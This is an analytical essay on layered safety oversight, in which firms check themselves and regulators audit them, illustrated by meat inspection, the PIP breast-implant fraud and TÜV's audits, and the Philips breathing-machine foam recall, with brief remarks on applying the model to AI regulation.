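# Layered oversight in which industry checks itself first and regulators referee

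## How self-checking under a public referee works

Under layered oversight, the company that makes a risky product checks it first, and a public body mainly checks whether the company's checking is sound. Governments use versions of this system for food, chemical plants, medical devices, aircraft and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). The company's own checks are its first-line self-assessment. The public body acts as a referee, which means it oversees the self-assessment and can act when the work is deficient. The state does not have to post an inspector on every production line, but the testing is left to a company that profits when its product passes.

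Meat processing illustrates the steps. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) ordered meat and poultry plants to adopt a procedure called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes it in detail. The plant draws a flow chart of its production and lists what could go wrong at each stage. It picks the points where it can remove or reduce a hazard, sets a limit for each (a minimum cooking temperature, say) and decides how often staff will measure. It also writes down how staff will find the cause, keep the affected meat off the market and prevent a repeat if a measurement falls outside the limit. The plant keeps records of all this. It doesn't need approval for its plan before it starts, but federal inspectors may later read the plan and records and take their own samples.

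Chemical companies also certify their own procedures. US workplace-safety rules from 1992 require companies that handle highly hazardous substances to certify their operating procedures every year and arrange a compliance audit every three years. Incidents and complaints then inform later checks. A chemical plant, for example, must consider past incidents when it ranks its hazards. A regulator may not read a firm's paperwork until there is an accident. The criminologist Braithwaite noted in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982) that, under the US oil-spill rules then in force, the Environmental Protection Agency reviewed a company's prevention plan only if a spill occurred. Until then, a professional engineer's certificate was enough.

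A process audit reviews whether a firm has sound procedures and follows them, as when an inspector reads a plant's temperature log. Inspectors can also run a product test, which examines the product itself, by sending a piece of meat to a laboratory. The log may cover every shift, but its value depends on whether staff filled it in accurately and chose a sound limit. The laboratory result does not depend on the firm's records or its chosen limit, but it covers a single sample, and meat sometimes has to ship before the result comes back. The USDA therefore paired its procedure with sampling for *E. coli* and *Salmonella* against fixed limits.

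### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

Under pure self-regulation, a firm or its trade association writes the rules, looks for breaches and decides what to do about them, without state involvement. Braithwaite thought this adequate where little public interest is at stake, and gave the durability of toys, as opposed to their safety, as an example. Under co-regulation, firms write or apply the detailed rules, while the state sets the aims and enforces them. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, use the term more narrowly, for self-regulation by an industry association with some government oversight. In one of their cases, Australian retailers negotiated a code for supermarket checkout scanners with the trade regulator and consumer groups. Under the code, a shopper who catches a wrong price gets the item free.

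Under enforced self-regulation, which Braithwaite proposed, the government compels each company to write rules fitted to its own operations. After citizens' groups have had a chance to comment, an agency approves the rules or sends them back as too weak. The company then sets up an internal inspection group, and government inspectors spend most of their time auditing that group's independence and toughness. If management overrules the group, the group's director must tell the agency or face criminal charges. Ayres and Braithwaite explain that the self-regulation is "enforced" both because the state requires it and because the state can punish breaches of the rules the firm wrote.

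Braithwaite found no complete scheme of this kind in 1982, but he found parts of it in use. American coal mine operators wrote their own roof-support plans for a federal agency to approve. In one case, a court sentenced a mine official to sixty days in prison for failing to follow an approved plan, after a roof fall had killed a miner. Ayres and Braithwaite later placed the model in the middle of a pyramid of interventions. A regulator starts with self-regulation at the base and escalates toward direct command and punishment when firms perform badly. They argue that the regulator will need the sanctions at the top less often if those sanctions are harsher.

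Management-based regulation requires firms to plan for and manage their risks but does not prescribe the means or the result. Coglianese and Lazer note that it resembles enforced self-regulation, though their category is wider. For example, the USDA does not approve a meat plant's plan in advance. Massachusetts gives firms even more freedom. It requires large users of toxic chemicals to draw up plans to reduce their use, but does not require them to follow those plans.

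Under direct product approval, the state examines a product, or the evidence about it, and decides whether to allow it before anyone may sell it. New drugs are the familiar example. The manufacturer still usually produces the evidence, so self-assessment remains, and it may get worse. A senior Australian drug executive told Braithwaite that if his company fudged a result, it was the health department's job to catch it.

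### When the management-based form fits

Coglianese and Lazer start from what a government can easily find out. If firms in an industry run similar operations and their technology is stable, the regulator can identify a good safety device and require every firm to install it. If harm is easy to measure, as with many emissions from a chimney, the regulator can set a limit and let firms choose how to meet it. When firms vary or change quickly, and the outputs that matter are hard to measure, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for regulating management instead. Under those conditions, a rule that prescribes equipment will suit some firms and fail at others, and a limit on results is unenforceable because nobody can tell who exceeded it.

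Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that AI meets both conditions. AI systems differ in purpose, design and training data, developers alter them often, and a general-purpose model has too many uses for any uniform performance test to cover. They make an exception for narrow applications, such as a car brake that uses AI, which can still take the ordinary brake test. The argument for process over product therefore weakens wherever someone can build a decent test.

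The two conditions show that the alternatives are poor, but not that firms will plan honestly. Coglianese and Lazer use a small model to work out when they will. Planning costs a firm an amount *C*. Carrying out the plan then brings it a net payoff *M*, which may be negative. The firm learns *M* only by planning, so beforehand it knows only the expected value, E(*M*). Without any law, the firm plans if E(*M*) is greater than *C*, and carries out the plan if *M* turns out to be positive.

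If both conditions hold, the state need not mandate anything. If planning looks too expensive but the plan would pay, the state need only force the firm to plan, which is the theory behind the Massachusetts law. If planning looks worthwhile but the results prove costly, the firm will study the problem and then stop, so the state has to compel action. If neither condition holds, the state must compel both planning and action. Coglianese and Lazer think this last situation is probably the most common. Food safety is an example, since investigators can rarely trace an illness to a particular plant.

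Their model also implies that a duty to fix hazards can discourage a firm from looking for them. Suppose a firm sees a 10 percent chance that planning will uncover a saving of $1 million. E(*M*) is $100,000, and the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. Now add a 10 percent chance that planning will uncover a hazard that the regulator will make the firm spend $2 million to fix. The expected value drops to minus $100,000, so the firm does better by not planning. Unless the state also compels the search and can see how the firm conducted it, the firm has a reason not to search, or to keep quiet about the results.

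### Knowledge, staff and the conflict of interest

The usual argument for the arrangement is that firms know more than the state and have more people. Ayres and Braithwaite cite an estimate that the US government monitored only 1 or 2 percent of safety-related activities at nuclear plants each year. In the securities trade, a self-regulating dealers' association inspected 45 percent of its members in 1968, while the federal regulator inspected 5.5 percent of the dealers outside the association the following year. Braithwaite also found that company inspections were more thorough at an Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, where three inspectors from headquarters came unannounced twice a year and usually stayed for more than a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, on a date the staff knew in advance.

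These figures count visits, but a visit is useful only if the inspector wants to find faults. Braithwaite conceded that companies may be more capable than the government of regulating their own conduct, but are "not necessarily more willing". He described how, when a drug is in short supply and big customers threaten to leave, the marketing manager presses the quality manager to pass a batch that is almost good enough. He had also met tough internal inspectors who often won these disputes, usually where they did not answer to the heads of manufacturing or marketing. But he accepted that no rule could fully guarantee their independence, because management can always find ways to make their working lives miserable.

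In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) apply both halves of this argument to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. They assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, and that regulators lack expertise and information. They recommend starting with broad principles under close outside supervision, urgently building up regulators' capacity, and moving toward specific rules over time. This advice depends heavily on a further assumption, that a regulator can judge a company's practices better than it can write detailed rules. Even if that is true, the regulator may not be able to judge those practices well enough. Coglianese and Lazer report that the USDA had inspectors in every meat plant it oversaw, but that government auditors found in 2002 that these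 inspectors typically lacked the expertise to evaluate the plans.

A regulator who cannot judge the substance of a company's self-checks will tend to judge the paperwork. The accounting scholar Power (1999) argued in *The Audit Society* that the public expects more of audits than they can deliver, and that audits often harm the organizations they examine by imposing values of their own. A plant manager who knows that the inspector will read the log has a reason to perfect it. Stricter rules may not solve this. Specific rules encourage box-ticking, as Schuett and colleagues point out, but vague rules leave an inspector with little to enforce.

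The 1978 US rules for drug-testing laboratories show how far removed a referee can be from the product. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required each laboratory to have an internal quality assurance unit. Companies objected that the unit would write less frankly if the FDA could read its reports, and the agency agreed not to ask for them routinely. Its inspectors checked that the unit existed and had working systems, but did not read its findings. Braithwaite proposed instead that such reports stay confidential only while management followed the unit's advice.

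### The arithmetic of detection

How much a referee adds depends on a simple product:

share of faults that escape = share the firm misses × share of those that the referee also misses

In an invented example, a product line has 100 faults and the firm misses 25 of them. If the referee catches half of those, 12.5 escape on average, so two mediocre checks together stop 87.5 percent of the faults.

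The calculation is accurate only if its second factor is, and that factor concerns the faults the firm has already missed. A referee who catches half of all faults may catch a far smaller share of these. The firm and the referee may have a shared blind spot, which is a kind of failure that both miss because they rely on the same assumption or scope. If 20 of the 25 missed faults lie in a shared blind spot, the referee can catch only half of the other five, and 22.5 faults escape. The second check then removes a tenth of what the firm missed, rather than half.

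For most of the twentieth century, American meat inspection had this kind of weakness. Federal inspectors judged carcasses by sight and smell, a method known as "poke and sniff", which is poor at detecting microbes. A plant that checked its own carcasses the same way would have passed the same contaminated meat, so a second inspection of this kind would have added almost nothing. In the invented case, a referee who became perfect at everything outside the blind spot would still let 20 faults through, while a mediocre referee whose new method made half the faults in the blind spot detectable would let through 17.5.

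The formula also leaves out whether the firm fixes the faults it finds. If the firm in the example finds 75 faults and leaves six uncorrected, those six reach customers along with the ones nobody saw, unless the referee notices them in the records and can force a correction.

### Four ways for self-assessment to fail

A firm's self-check can miss a fault because the firm did not look for it. Coglianese and Crum mention a ban on racial variables in AI models. A developer could confirm that its model uses no such variables and still sell a model that discriminates through zip codes, which correlate with race. The paperwork for the check would be complete and truthful, so a process audit limited to the same question would pass the developer. Someone would have to test the model for discrimination, or wait for complaints, to find the fault.

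In other cases the firm saw the fault and understated it. A quality manager at a drug company told Braithwaite that his laboratory kept reporting that the product was full strength. He suspected that when a test came out at 80 percent, the staff assumed the test was wrong and wrote down 100, so he began slipping weak samples into the batches to see whether the staff would report them. No one in his account meant to deceive, which is partly why understatement is hard to spot. Each layer of a company also passes bad news up in vaguer terms, so managers at the top can truthfully say that nobody told them.

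A fault can also be reported clearly and not acted on. Before the disaster over the cholesterol drug MER/29, two competitors of its maker, Richardson-Merrell, tested the drug and found it dangerous. They warned the company, which ignored them, and no industry body existed to receive the results. The danger had been detected, but nobody had both the knowledge and the power to stop the sales. Braithwaite's duty to report overruled advice would fill this gap. A process audit can also work well against this kind of failure if the referee is allowed to open the file that contains the warning.

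Finally, the firm or someone in it may hide the fault. One medical director suspected a scientist of running 10 trials of a drug and inventing the other 90. As an insider, he could quietly compare the claimed trials with the number of animals and the amount of drug taken from the stores, a check that Braithwaite thought practically impossible for a government investigator. When the company itself hides the fault, the referee has no such insider to help, and the company uses the very records that a process audit depends on to deceive. Coglianese and Lazer list penalties for falsified data, protection for whistleblowers and independent measurement among the possible remedies.

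A regulator's conduct can make companies more or less tempted to hide problems. In 1979 the drug company SmithKline discovered contaminants in two of its nasal sprays, praised the employee who found them and told the FDA it was recalling 1.2 million bottles. Its executives told Braithwaite they felt discouraged when the FDA issued a press release implying that the agency had found the problem and forced the recall.

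## PIP breast implants and the audit of a quality system

Between 2002 and 2010 the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with an unapproved industrial silicone. In those years TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, regularly audited PIP's quality management system (its documented procedures for design, production, complaints and correcting faults) and passed it every time. PIP's managers had deceived TÜV, and French courts convicted them of fraud. But French judges also held that TÜV should have noticed from PIP's purchasing records that the company was making implants without buying the approved gel.

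### What the auditors had to look at

Under the EU's 1993 medical device directive, a manufacturer had to show that a product met legal requirements before selling it, a procedure called conformity assessment. For breast implants, this meant obtaining a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that an EU state designates to assess products or quality systems. (The EU's AI Act also uses notified bodies.) The manufacturer could choose any notified body in Europe and paid for its work. Once it had the certificate, it could put the CE mark on its implants and sell them in every member state. National regulators did not approve the implants beforehand, but they could inspect and test them once they were on sale. The French regulator was the health products agency Afssaps, whose *Situation Update on Checking Procedures Performed by the Health Authorities* (2012) describes its dealings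 with PIP.

The notified body visited the factory to audit the quality system, then returned about once a year to check that the manufacturer was following its procedures. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class in 2003, the notified body also had to examine a design dossier describing the product. The manufacturer had to declare any change of raw material in advance. Auditors gave their reports to the manufacturer, and the directive did not require them to send copies to the regulator. TÜV did not forward its annual reports to the regulator, Afssaps, according to the agency's executive summary, *Situation update of the controls regarding the Poly Implant Prothèse company* (2012).

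TÜV audited PIP twelve times between July 1997 and January 2010, and every audit ended favourably. The Court of Justice of the European Union noted in its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* that TÜV announced all its visits between 1998 and 2008 in advance and never ordered an examination of the implants. TÜV Rheinland maintains in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that its role was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test the final products.

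### How PIP hid the gel

PIP's dossier specified a gel from the American manufacturer NuSil. Criminal investigators found that PIP began using another gel in October 2002. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told inspectors in 2010 that he had "always" filled the smooth and textured implants with the company's own gel, made from a silicone oil called Baysilone. An employee later told Afssaps that the company had no written procedure for making this gel.

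*Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, details the concealment. PIP's staff deleted purchases of the unapproved gel from the computerised records and hid the gel only when they learned of an upcoming audit. The design files, batch files and manufacturing instructions that TÜV's auditors received all referred to the approved gel.

But nobody falsified the record of NuSil gel purchases. Purchases fell sharply from 2002, and in 2004 PIP bought no NuSil gel, although it made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department at audits between November 2004 and February 2009, but nobody compared the amount of gel with the number of implants. The auditors told investigators that checking raw material supplies was one of the first steps of such an audit. The German courts worked from a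 different account, in which TÜV had never inspected PIP's business records.

TÜV argued that this comparison was harder than it sounds because an auditor would have had to pick out one gel among many raw materials, work out how much each model needed, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. The argument is good for a shortfall of 10 or 20 percent but much weaker for a year with no purchases. The court noted that simply asking NuSil about its deliveries would have settled the matter.

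PIP's self-assessment had also found that its own gel seeped through the implant shell more than NuSil's did, which Afssaps thought might explain the ruptures. The company had no documents on whether the gel was safe in the body. PIP's managers therefore had evidence of a problem but withheld it, and an auditor who relied on their files could not have learned of it.

### What the French regulator knew

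Afssaps suspended PIP's silicone implants in December 2000 because safety data were missing, lifted the suspension the following April, and inspected the factory in June 2001. The inspectors found weak quality assurance of raw materials and one batch in which staff had mixed the gel's two components at 2.7 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. PIP attributed this to a weighing error. Afssaps accepted PIP's corrections and did not return for almost nine years. It also did not know that the FDA had inspected PIP in May 2000 and sent it a warning letter.

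The agency also asked PIP for five implants in 2001 and tested their gel, with normal results. If the criminal investigators dated the gel substitution correctly, PIP made these implants before the substitution began. The test may have been accurate, but nobody repeated it. In 2009 the agency had the equivalent of five full-time inspectors for medical devices, in a market with several thousand manufacturers and distributors.

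After 2001, Afssaps relied on reports of ruptures and other incidents from surgeons and PIP. The percentages below are cumulative ruptures as a share of all PIP silicone implants sold in France.

| Year | Ruptures surgeons reported that year | Cumulative rate, surgeons' reports | Cumulative rate, including PIP's reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 5 | 0.05% | 0.26% |
| 2008 | 21 | 0.07% | 0.44% |
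| 2009 | 29 | 0.11% | 0.61% |

Afssaps compared brands using only the surgeons' reports and set aside those from manufacturers. On that measure PIP was still within the normal range in 2009, slightly below a competitor, Sebbin, at 0.12 percent. The agency believed PIP's own figures were much higher because PIP reported its incidents more fully than other manufacturers did. By the end of 2009 the combined reports listed 448 ruptures among 73,251 implants. PIP was thus still reporting many of its ruptures while it hid its raw material.

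Surgeons, however, reported too few ruptures. After the scandal broke, they told Afssaps of 85 more that had happened by the end of 2009, which would have roughly doubled PIP's rupture rate based on surgeons' reports. This slightly overstates how much worse PIP would have looked than other brands, since surgeons presumably under-reported those too and had less reason to go back through their files for them.

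A Marseille surgeon raised the alarm in November 2008, when he emailed Afssaps about poor implants from two manufacturers he did not name. He got no reply. In October 2009 he sent a registered letter listing 13 destroyed PIP implants and asking for the results of the physical and chemical tests he said the agency had "probably" done. Afssaps answered in March 2010. An internal report that Mediapart obtained argued that the agency could have withdrawn the implants in 2007 or 2008 if it had responded faster to the evidence.

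### The inspection of March 2010

In November 2009 a member of the national committee on device incidents forwarded photographs of raw-material containers that had not come from NuSil. One of the labels carried PIP's name. Afssaps summoned the company in December, and PIP replied that ruptures had risen because sales had. Some of the documents it sent over the following weeks did not match. TÜV audited PIP on site from 25 to 27 January 2010 and again found the quality system compliant.

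Afssaps began its inspection on 16 March. It had given PIP five days' notice because its inspection unit did not yet suspect fraud. But the day before the visit, the inspector received a photograph of containers of another silicone material, and he discovered the substitution on the second day of the inspection. Afssaps suspended the implants on 29 March, and PIP went into liquidation the next day.

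This sequence suggests that advance notice was not the whole problem, contrary to the common view. The successful inspection was also announced, but the inspector knew what to look for. TÜV's auditors, who had given notice too, had no such lead and found nothing seven weeks earlier. Afssaps doubted that a surprise inspection in earlier years would have uncovered so elaborate a fraud. French judges disagreed, because PIP's staff hid the gel only when they knew auditors were coming. The judges' view deserves more weight because they could draw on the criminal investigation, while Afssaps had its own record to defend.

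About 30,000 women in France had PIP implants when sales stopped, according to the page accompanying *The safety of PIP silicone breast implants* (2012), an opinion by the EU scientific committee SCENIHR. ANSM (2013), the successor to Afssaps, reported that 10,900 women had had theirs removed as a precaution by the end of 2012. Ruptured implants had lasted 6.3 years on average, whereas breast implants usually last more than ten. Among women who had their implants removed, 1,726 had at least one adverse effect, mostly inflammation. French cancer experts found no evidence of a higher cancer risk than with other implants.

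### Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV for 40,000 euros, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. Two German courts rejected her claim. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the directive required of a notified body.

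The Court ruled in February 2017 that a notified body had no general obligation to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. The directive permitted unannounced visits but did not require them. But the Court also held that a notified body must be alert, and that if it has evidence that a device may not comply, it must take all necessary steps to decide whether the certificate should stand. The judges added that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left national law to determine when patients can claim damages from them.

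Under this rule, an auditor who looks at less will have less evidence, and so fewer duties. The duty to fix hazards in Coglianese and Lazer's model has the same weakness. The evidence on PIP was also in different places. Afssaps received the rupture reports, while TÜV had access to the purchasing records but, as it pointed out in court, no right to the rupture reports.

### The French litigation

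The French courts had to decide whether TÜV had evidence that should have alerted it. A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021). An appeal court reversed that judgment, and the reversal would have forced some 1,700 women to repay compensation. The Cour de cassation overturned the reversal in October 2018 (Medical Xpress, *Top French court nixes ruling on faulty breast implants*, 2018). In a separate case, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) held TÜV liable, admitting 13,456 claimants and rejecting 6,205. The Paris court also found TÜV liable that year, but only for the period from September 2006 to April 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin.

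In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance. It called the mismatch between gel and implants an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit. But it struck down the award of damages in the Aix case because the lower court had held TÜV liable for implants certified from April 2001. The fraud began only in late 2002, and the auditors should have spotted the missing purchases in November 2004. The judges left the appeal court in Lyon to decide how much TÜV owed and to whom, and the parties could appeal that decision too.

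### The hip that should have failed

PIP had lied to its notified body. In 2012 journalists from the BMJ and the *Daily Telegraph* tested how notified bodies would respond when a manufacturer disclosed a product's faults. They invented a metal hip replacement, the Changi TMH, based on one that its manufacturer had recalled worldwide. Their dossier disclosed that tests had shown potentially toxic levels of metal ions in the body, Medindia reported. They approached 14 of the 78 notified bodies, according to a BMJ editor's article reposted on the blog Schiwago (2012). *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012) described a meeting in Seoul at which reporters posed as a Chinese device company.

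Notified bodies in Slovakia and the Czech Republic provisionally approved the hip. One representative told the reporters that his organisation was on the manufacturer's side, not the patients', and that its fee depended on whether the product passed, according to Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*. In Turkey, two notified bodies offered to loosen requirements to speed up approval, according to Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business*. SGS, another certifier, said its technical review would have caught the fault.

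No notified body issued a final certificate, so the test is better evidence of how these companies sought business than of how well they reviewed dossiers. Even so, a manufacturer needed only one certificate to sell across the EU. If most notified bodies were strict, a manufacturer with a poor product could still look for one that was not. (Experiments on who pays the auditor, covered later, examine this incentive more directly.)

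### Unannounced audits and the 2017 regulation

The European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* attributed the long delay in discovering the PIP fraud to the lack of laboratory tests and to audits that were always announced. Afssaps called for surprise inspections that would systematically compare raw materials with finished products. In a 2013 recommendation, the Commission asked notified bodies to make unannounced audits at least once every three years, check samples of devices and reconcile purchases of critical materials with output. This was only guidance, and Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* reported that the Schmitt ruling left the industry unsure whether unannounced audits were compulsory.

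The EU adopted Regulation 2017/745 two months after the Schmitt judgment and has applied it since May 2021. The regulation now requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers of higher-risk devices without notice at least once every five years and to test a sample of the products or of the production process. Before designating a notified body, national authorities must also assess it jointly with experts from the Commission and other member states. The manufacturer still chooses and pays its notified body.

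PIP's fraud lasted almost seven and a half years, so a limit of five years between surprise visits would have guaranteed at least one, and a limit of three years at least two. In September 2010, Afssaps began inspecting other companies in the French breast implant market and testing samples in its laboratories, and the results give some idea of what such checks can find. Of six manufacturers, two received formal notices to comply, and a third faced a draft order over major changes that it had not reported to its notified body. None had committed a fraud like PIP's, but all had been selling implants under the same system of certificates and audits.

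In December 2025 the Commission proposed loosening the regulation, partly by ending the fixed five-year limit on certificates. TÜV renewed PIP's certificate in 2007, five years into the fraud, so the case gives little reason to keep that limit. The case for keeping surprise visits, sample tests and the comparison of materials with output is much stronger.

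## US device quality systems and the Philips breathing-machine recall

PIP deceived its auditors, whereas at Philips Respironics, a maker of breathing machines near Pittsburgh, the evidence of a dangerous fault was in ordinary company files: complaints, laboratory reports and records of management meetings. The FDA had always had the right to read most of these files. The company recalled millions of machines in June 2021, five years after tests had shown that the foam inside some of them was breaking down.

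### What a device maker must check

The FDA inspects device makers itself rather than through a notified body. But once a product is on the market, the agency depends largely on the maker's quality management system to find faults.

The system begins with design controls. The maker writes down what users need, analyses how the device could fail, and tests whether the finished design suits those users. It must check any later design change before introducing it. After sales begin, the maker logs and investigates complaints. It has 30 days to report to the FDA any death or serious injury the device may have caused, and any malfunction that could cause harm.

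When complaints point to a recurring fault, the maker should open a corrective and preventive action (CAPA). Staff look for the cause, fix it and check that the fix worked. If the maker corrects or removes sold devices to reduce a health risk, it must tell the FDA within 10 working days. The maker also audits its own system, and its executives review the results.

FDA investigators visit plants from time to time, choosing them partly by risk. An investigator who finds problems lists them on a Form 483. The agency can follow up with a warning letter or go to court. In practice, makers recall their own products. The FDA has had the power to order a recall since 1990 but has used it only four times, most recently in 1992, according to *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress.

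### Internal audits and the 2026 rule

For decades, FDA investigators did not routinely read device makers' internal audits, supplier audits or management reviews. The agency had made a similar concession to drug-testing laboratories in 1978 so that companies would write frankly about their own faults.

That protection ended on 2 February 2026, when the Quality Management System Regulation took effect. The regulation adopts ISO 13485, an international standard that many other countries already use. The FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026), a page of questions and answers, confirms that investigators may now read all three kinds of document, including those written before the rule took effect. The agency reasons that makers already show them to other regulators, so showing them to the FDA adds no burden. A certificate under the standard does not exempt a plant from FDA inspection.

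In February, an older FDA policy guide was still on the agency's website and marked as current, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *A QMSR State of Mind* (2026). In that guide, the FDA promises not to review internal audit reports during routine inspections. The regulation and the new inspection instructions are clear enough that a company would be unwise to rely on the guide.

The old worry that companies will be less frank has also returned. FDA Law Blog's *Understanding FDA’s Risk-Based Inspection Model Under QMSR* says companies may put less detail in their internal audits now that the FDA can read them. The blog also notes that many American companies already open these records to ISO auditors, which suggests that the loss of detail may be small, although ISO auditors, unlike the FDA, cannot send warning letters. It is too early to tell from inspection results whether audits have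 become less detailed. According to RAPS's *FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections*, the most common objections under the new rule that an FDA official listed in May 2026 concerned risk management, purchasing and complaint handling. The FDA had objected to all three at Philips in 2021.

### The first foam complaints and tests

Philips Respironics belongs to the Dutch company Royal Philips. Its CPAP and BiPAP machines blow air through a mask to keep a sleeper's airway open, and its Trilogy ventilators support people who cannot breathe well enough on their own. To muffle noise, the company fitted many of these machines with a polyester-based polyurethane foam. In heat and humidity, the foam can break into particles and give off gases, which the machine then blows toward the patient's lungs.

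The FDA (2021) set out most of the chronology in a Form 483 after inspecting the company's plant in Murrysville, Pennsylvania. A Form 483 contains an investigator's observations and is not a final ruling, but the investigator here quoted dated company documents at length.

The FDA received the earliest hints of the problem. In 2011 Philips sent it a report of a "black substance in the air path" of a ventilator, according to ProPublica's *How the FDA Failed to Protect Millions of People*, an investigation with the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette*. In 2014 the FDA co-hosted a meeting on ventilator safety, which covered the danger that materials inside the machines could contaminate the air. Nobody seems to have connected that general warning with reports about Philips.

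The evidence inside Philips became specific in October 2015, when the company received two complaints about Trilogy ventilators. On 30 October it wrote to its foam supplier about degradation. By 25 November another Philips company had told its technicians to replace the air inlet assembly of Trilogy ventilators as routine maintenance. Philips Respironics knew about this instruction but did not investigate.

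In April 2016, analysis of foam from the two complaints showed that the polymer was breaking apart and becoming brittle. In August the supplier confirmed by email that the foam was likely to degrade, and a test report concluded that such foams "show bad resistance against high humidity in combination with high temperature". A follow-up report in November found that foams of another type lasted far better. By the end of 2016 Philips had identified the fault, its likely cause and a better material, but the FDA investigator found that the company had not carried out a risk analysis or changed the design in response to any of these tests.

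### The inquiry of 2018

On 12 April 2018 Philips opened a preliminary inquiry, after degraded foam had got into the motors and air paths of Trilogy ventilators and caused at least one to fail. Under the company's procedure at the time, an inquiry became a formal CAPA only if a review board or its delegates approved. Philips closed this inquiry on 20 June without it becoming a formal CAPA.

The inquiry included a health assessment that counted 17 cases and rated harm as unlikely. The assessors reasoned that a patient's upper airway would catch large particles, and that a humidifier or bacterial filter would help stop them before they reached it. But the ventilators were for people whose lungs might not work normally. Some breathed through a tracheostomy, an opening in the neck that bypasses the upper airway. Patients could also use the ventilators without a humidifier or filter. The company's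 instructions allowed such a low rating after actual harm only if the incident was isolated.

The inquiry was also too narrow, because it covered only the Trilogy ventilators although many CPAP and BiPAP machines contained the same foam. Philips had received about 80 complaints of degraded foam in its other machines between 2014 and 2017. An outside auditor who checked only whether the company had completed its health assessment would have found a finished document, signed and dated.

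On 12 June, Philips told service staff to replace the foam parts in the ventilators during maintenance. It did not check whether this worked or report the correction to the FDA. According to an internal email from August, testing had confirmed that the foam broke down in high heat and humidity, and the company had decided to keep it in the Trilogy design.

Psychology may explain part of such a decision. Medical Xpress' *Medical device managers rely on physicians to screen out defects* (2018) describes a behavioural study by two American business schools, in which managers sometimes relied on doctors to notice a visible defect instead of recalling the product. Some also hesitated to order a recall until they understood the root cause. Philips similarly relied on technicians to replace worn foam, but it could hardly claim not to know the cause, because its tests had pointed to it two years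 earlier.

### From formal investigation to recall

In January 2019 two tests of Philips's popular DreamStation sleep machine found formaldehyde above tolerable limits. Philips's reports on these tests are dated a year later. In May 2019 the company learned that four CPAP machines had come back to a service centre with degraded foam, and in June it opened a formal corrective and preventive action (CAPA) that at last covered ventilators, CPAP and BiPAP machines together.

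The problem then reached the top of the business. From 31 January 2020, executives discussed the foam at every management review meeting, with the heads of the business and of quality present. The findings they could draw on became steadily worse:

- In July 2020 a biological risk assessment rated exposure to the degraded foam as "of concern", with potential for cancer and genetic damage.
- In December 2020 a further assessment concluded that the degraded foam was not biocompatible, meaning not safe for contact with the body, and posed a significant risk.
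- In January 2021 laboratory tests found the foam mutagenic and toxic to cells.

The investigator found that management took no further corrective action until April 2021. Philips told the FDA of the danger that month and announced the recall on 14 June. Its quality system had understated the fault in 2018. The company's toxicologists later reported the danger plainly, but its executives took more than a year to act.

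In its *Respironics field action FAQ* (2023), Philips says it evaluated and addressed complaints about possible foam degradation in the years before 2021. The documents partly support this, since Philips did run tests, change its maintenance and open two inquiries. But they do not show that anyone before 2019 looked at the foam in all the machines that contained it.

### What reached the FDA

Counts of complaints about the foam vary widely. The largest comes from an FDA investigator's search of the company's files for eight words, including "foam", "black" and "airway". The search returned many complaints unrelated to the foam, so its total is not a count of failures. ProPublica's *Philips Kept Warnings About Dangerous CPAPs Secret* instead used the number of complaints about the recalled machines that Philips should have sent to the FDA earlier.

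| Number | What it covers | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| Over 222,000 | Complaints from 2008 to 2021 containing any of eight words | FDA investigator |
| Over 3,700 | Complaints that Philips withheld over 11 years | ProPublica |
| 1,254 | Complaints confirmed as involving degraded foam, 2014 to April 2021 | Philips, in 2021 |
| 110 | The part of those 1,254 that arrived from 2014 to 2017 | Philips, in 2021 |
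| 17 | Cases considered in the 2018 inquiry | Philips, in 2018 |
| 30 | Reports describing degraded foam that Philips sent to the FDA, 2011 to April 2021 | FDA |

Part of the first-line failure was that Philips could not reliably retrieve its own evidence. Its list of 1,254 complaints omitted seven of the 17 it had already examined in 2018. When its staff searched the FDA's public database for reports of foam degradation in Trilogy ventilators, they found three, although at least 14 of those 17 complaints had a report there.

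The FDA told ProPublica that the 30 foam reports did not indicate harm to patients, and that the debris described in hundreds of more general contamination reports could have come from outside the machines. It said that staff read all complaints, but did not say when they had read these. Philips said it had not initially thought it needed to report the late complaints and had submitted them "out of an abundance of caution".

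Thirty reports over a decade are easy to miss in a system that now receives two to four million a year. If Philips had sent everything it later confirmed, the FDA would have had about forty times as many, so the company bears most of the responsibility. But some of the 30 were explicit, such as one in 2020 that described deteriorated foam, and the agency had other reasons to look closely at Philips. In 2011 it cited Philips businesses for failing to turn over complaints about medical scanners and defibrillators. A court later barred Philips from distributing defibrillators in the United States, and the order stood until 2020.

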